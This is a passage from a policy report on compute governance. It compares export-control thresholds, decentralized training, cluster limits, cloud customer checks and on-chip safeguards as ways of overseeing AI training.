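Eight data centres just under the limit would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Training across eight groups takes about 1.5 times as much computation, so this would match a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP in one place. Whether the rule keeps a customer near the scale of Hunyuan-Large or only limits the size of each contract therefore depends on what counts as "linked". Google has trained across four regions over modest links, but its largest such model had 12 billion parameters, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would normally produce a model more than twenty times as large.

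Governments have some ways to deal with arrangements that no single exporter knows about. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These measures would also hurt innocent companies in those countries.

### Do gaming cards count?

The fastest commodity chips are covered. Morrison Foerster lists the covered goods as those in entry 3A090, except its paragraph on high-bandwidth memory, and those in the related entries for computers that contain such chips. The RTX 4090 and 5090 fall under 3A090 because their TPP is above 4,800, but the weaker versions NVIDIA makes for China do not.

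| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches 12 million TPP | Covered by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 D, for China | 4,750 | 2,526 | No |

A data centre with only RTX 5090 D cards would hold nothing that needs a licence under this rule, however many cards it had. This gap probably matters little for rented computing power, because Chinese companies can buy the cards at home. But it means no American rule counts the cards they buy there.

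The gap depends on the distinction between chips for data centres and chips for everyone else. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security told chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres unless the designer shows otherwise. The November rule leaves designers in some countries, including China, fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The rule makes it harder to have new processors made abroad as supposedly ordinary chips, but doesn't affect the existing gaming cards.

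### How much does scattered training weaken the limits?

Dean Ball argues broadly against compute thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers startups and other small developers. Raising it would let capable models fall below it, because developers also learn to get the same ability from less computation. Ball notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release.

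Ball thinks scattered training adds a further difficulty because developers could split 10^26 operations in many ways. A rule that requires cloud companies to identify only their largest customers also makes public how much computing everyone else can use anonymously. When Ball wrote, nobody knew whether one run could span different companies' data centres or different kinds of chip. Covenant-72B and Google's tests have since shown that both are possible, though the mixed-chip test used a small model. Covenant-72B used only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP, so scattered training does not yet threaten the threshold Ball discussed.

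Kryś and colleagues call splitting a run into smaller jobs at several cloud providers "compute structuring", after the practice of dividing cash deposits to avoid bank reporting. Ansari cites a theoretical example from the research organisation RAND in which the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model, would appear as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues expect this to be hard to detect unless providers share information. They think low-communication training has made it much more feasible, but they do not know how likely anyone is to try it.

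They still expect chip controls to keep their value. Low-communication methods change where the computation can happen but do not reduce the amount needed, so whoever has the most good chips keeps the advantage. Large companies can also adopt any method that small groups invent. Chinese developers' complaints about scarce computing power and the growing gap in 2026 between internet training runs and the frontier support this argument.

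The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are less worried about detection. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they say that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier training run, even one spread over several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing power. The article adds that the buildings would still be too large to hide and the fibre between them would require visible construction.

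The last point is now weaker, because Google's test across four regions needed no more speed than existing connections between data centres can provide. The ownership argument is strong at the frontier but weaker at lower levels. At $30,000 each, the 758 H200s that reach the November limit would cost about $23 million, which far more than a dozen companies could afford. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning could make scattered training more attractive, because it requires less communication.

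In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie judge that training very powerful models across many home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible", where "very powerful" is relative to the best models of the time. They accept that reaching a given ability takes less computation each year, but they expect those with the most chips to stay ahead and to use their better models for defence. In that case, a government would only have to control the frontier as it advances.

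*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) starts from a fixed level of danger instead. Some models might be able to cause a catastrophe, or help build others that can, and the existence of better models elsewhere would not make them safer. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, it would take between 16 months and five years before 16 H100s running for 100 days could train a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP today. Barnett thinks that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

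Most of the disagreement about thresholds comes from this difference in aim. People who expect limits to last are mainly thinking of the largest models, where the limits do look robust. But as training gets cheaper, any fixed limit will eventually fail to block a given ability, even if nobody splits up a training run. How soon that matters depends on whether defences improve as fast as Aarne and Petrie hope. They assume that the leaders will share or deploy those defences widely, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

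### The argument that shared training is safer

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research, argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that some risks could fall if many parties trained a model together without having to trust each other, and nobody could extract the complete parameters. Long expects this to spread power more widely and weaken the race between companies. Outsiders would know the training data and methods, which would make hidden flaws easier to find. Because no one would hold the whole model, no one could remove its safeguards alone, which anyone can do with an open-weight model.

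Long also names the main danger, the "No-Off Problem". A company can switch off its servers, but a shared model would keep running as long as enough participants stayed online, and those who earned money from it would have reason to stay. Outsiders might stop a dangerous training run by deliberately contributing bad work, but only if the network checked contributions imperfectly, so better checking would make the network harder to stop.

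Long has a commercial interest in the argument. Existing networks do not yet have the properties that either the benefits or the danger depend on. Pluralis screened the contributors to its 8-billion-parameter model and probably supplied most of the computing power, so it could have stopped the training run. A regulator would also have known whom to contact.

### Counting memory and registering clusters

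*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them, which it lists as Scher, Al Ramiah, Miotti and Aguirre, set numerical limits. The H100 equivalents in the table are based on peak 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Training runs to ban above | Training runs to license or monitor above | Clusters to license or monitor above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
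| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The cluster limits depend heavily on keeping small clusters from working together. Sixteen H100s at 30% utilisation perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days, so 25 such clusters working together would reach the total that Scher's proposal bans. Under Aguirre's proposal, four unmonitored clusters together would reach the 10^25 FLOP at which a run needs a licence or monitoring.

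Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with this. In the best-tested low-communication methods, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a site with little memory can only help train a small one. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter has about 91 billion parameters, and at eight bytes each, training it takes about 730 GB of memory at every site. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, so the memory limit would have to be much stricter than the chip limit, allowing only about nine H100s, five H200s or 30 RTX 4090s.

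Memory would also be a fairer measure of gaming cards than of some data-centre chips. An RTX 4090 and an H100 have almost the same memory for their speed, while an H200 has nearly twice as much. Developers might respond by splitting each copy of the model across several sites, as Pluralis does, but models trained that way have been far smaller than 91 billion parameters.

Running a large model also takes a lot of memory. A company running DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its own staff would need at least 864 GB, even at 4 bits per parameter, so it would exceed a 730 GB limit without training anything. An official could exempt such users only by checking what they do.

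Barnett's alternative, a lower limit on cluster size, would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Two ordinary AI servers contain 16 H100s, so many university departments and small companies would already be subject to Scher's limit.

A registry would let inspectors locate chips before asking how they are used. Ansari considers it achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on manufacturers' records and follow it with random inspections. They favour a low threshold for registration because it costs little and makes closer oversight possible later. That possibility is also a concern, because an owner who registers a few servers today can't know what a later government will demand, and Ansari notes warnings that oppressive officials could misuse a registry.

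*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of clusters.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long and with what network traffic, because they need the data for billing. Ansari therefore rates this monitoring as possible now. Under one proposal, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The January 2026 licensing policy already requires the final recipient of H200-class chips in China to screen its users, to keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

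When a run is split across providers, each one sees only its own part. Sharing records between providers would help, but it would also reveal to competitors or governments how much computing power each customer buys. Customer checks are of little use against a company with its own warehouse of gaming cards, because it isn't a provider's customer.

Software can try to recognise AI training from a job's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in tests, though nobody has systematically tested it against people who try to deceive it. Even without deception, it would flag many innocent customers' jobs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are of interest to the regulator, and the software misclassifies 5% of each group. It would flag 95 of the 100 and 495 of the others, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Each false alarm could mean an identity check or a delay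 for a researcher or small business.

### Safeguards inside chips

Some proposals would make chips report on their own use or restrict it. Location checks are the closest to being ready. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Location checks would help find chips that have left the country they were sold to, but they don't show what the chips are computing.

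A meter inside each chip could count operations and so replace the developer's own report. One design uses 10,000 security circuits of about 40,000 transistors each, which together would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had the feature. Older chips would keep working without meters in the meantime.

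Limiting the links between chips seems the most direct answer to aggregation. Ansari describes one idea that would let chips communicate quickly within an approved group, but at less than 1 GB per second (8 Gbit/s) with anything outside it. That cap is above the 2 to 5 Gbit/s that Google used to train one model across four regions, and above the 4.3 Gbit/s that a model of DeepSeek V3's size would need if its sites exchanged updates every 100 steps. The restriction would obstruct ordinary training and scientific simulations that span many groups of chips, but it would hardly slow the methods it is supposed to stop.

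Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls should consider memory bandwidth and the networking inside servers. The US now counts memory bandwidth in its licensing policy for China. Such limits can also affect gamers, since the RTX 5090 D v2 that NVIDIA sells in China has slower memory than its predecessor.

The strongest proposals would let a regulator disable a chip remotely by refusing to renew its licence. Countries that import chips have reason to object, since a few governments could then switch off their data centres. Ansari considers the idea technically unproven and politically speculative.

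Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer GPUs from such a system. They expect intelligence agencies and inspectors to notice if a state or large company used them in bulk, and they think the harm to trade and ordinary users would outweigh the benefit of restricting them. If small numbers of cards did turn out to be dangerous, they suggest milder steps, such as encouraging manufacturers to sell most consumer chips in a form that runs only approved software, as current game consoles do, or putting a small tax on fast networking. Students and hobbyists who now program their gaming cards would lose some of that freedom or pay more for it. The millions of cards already in people's homes would stay as they are.
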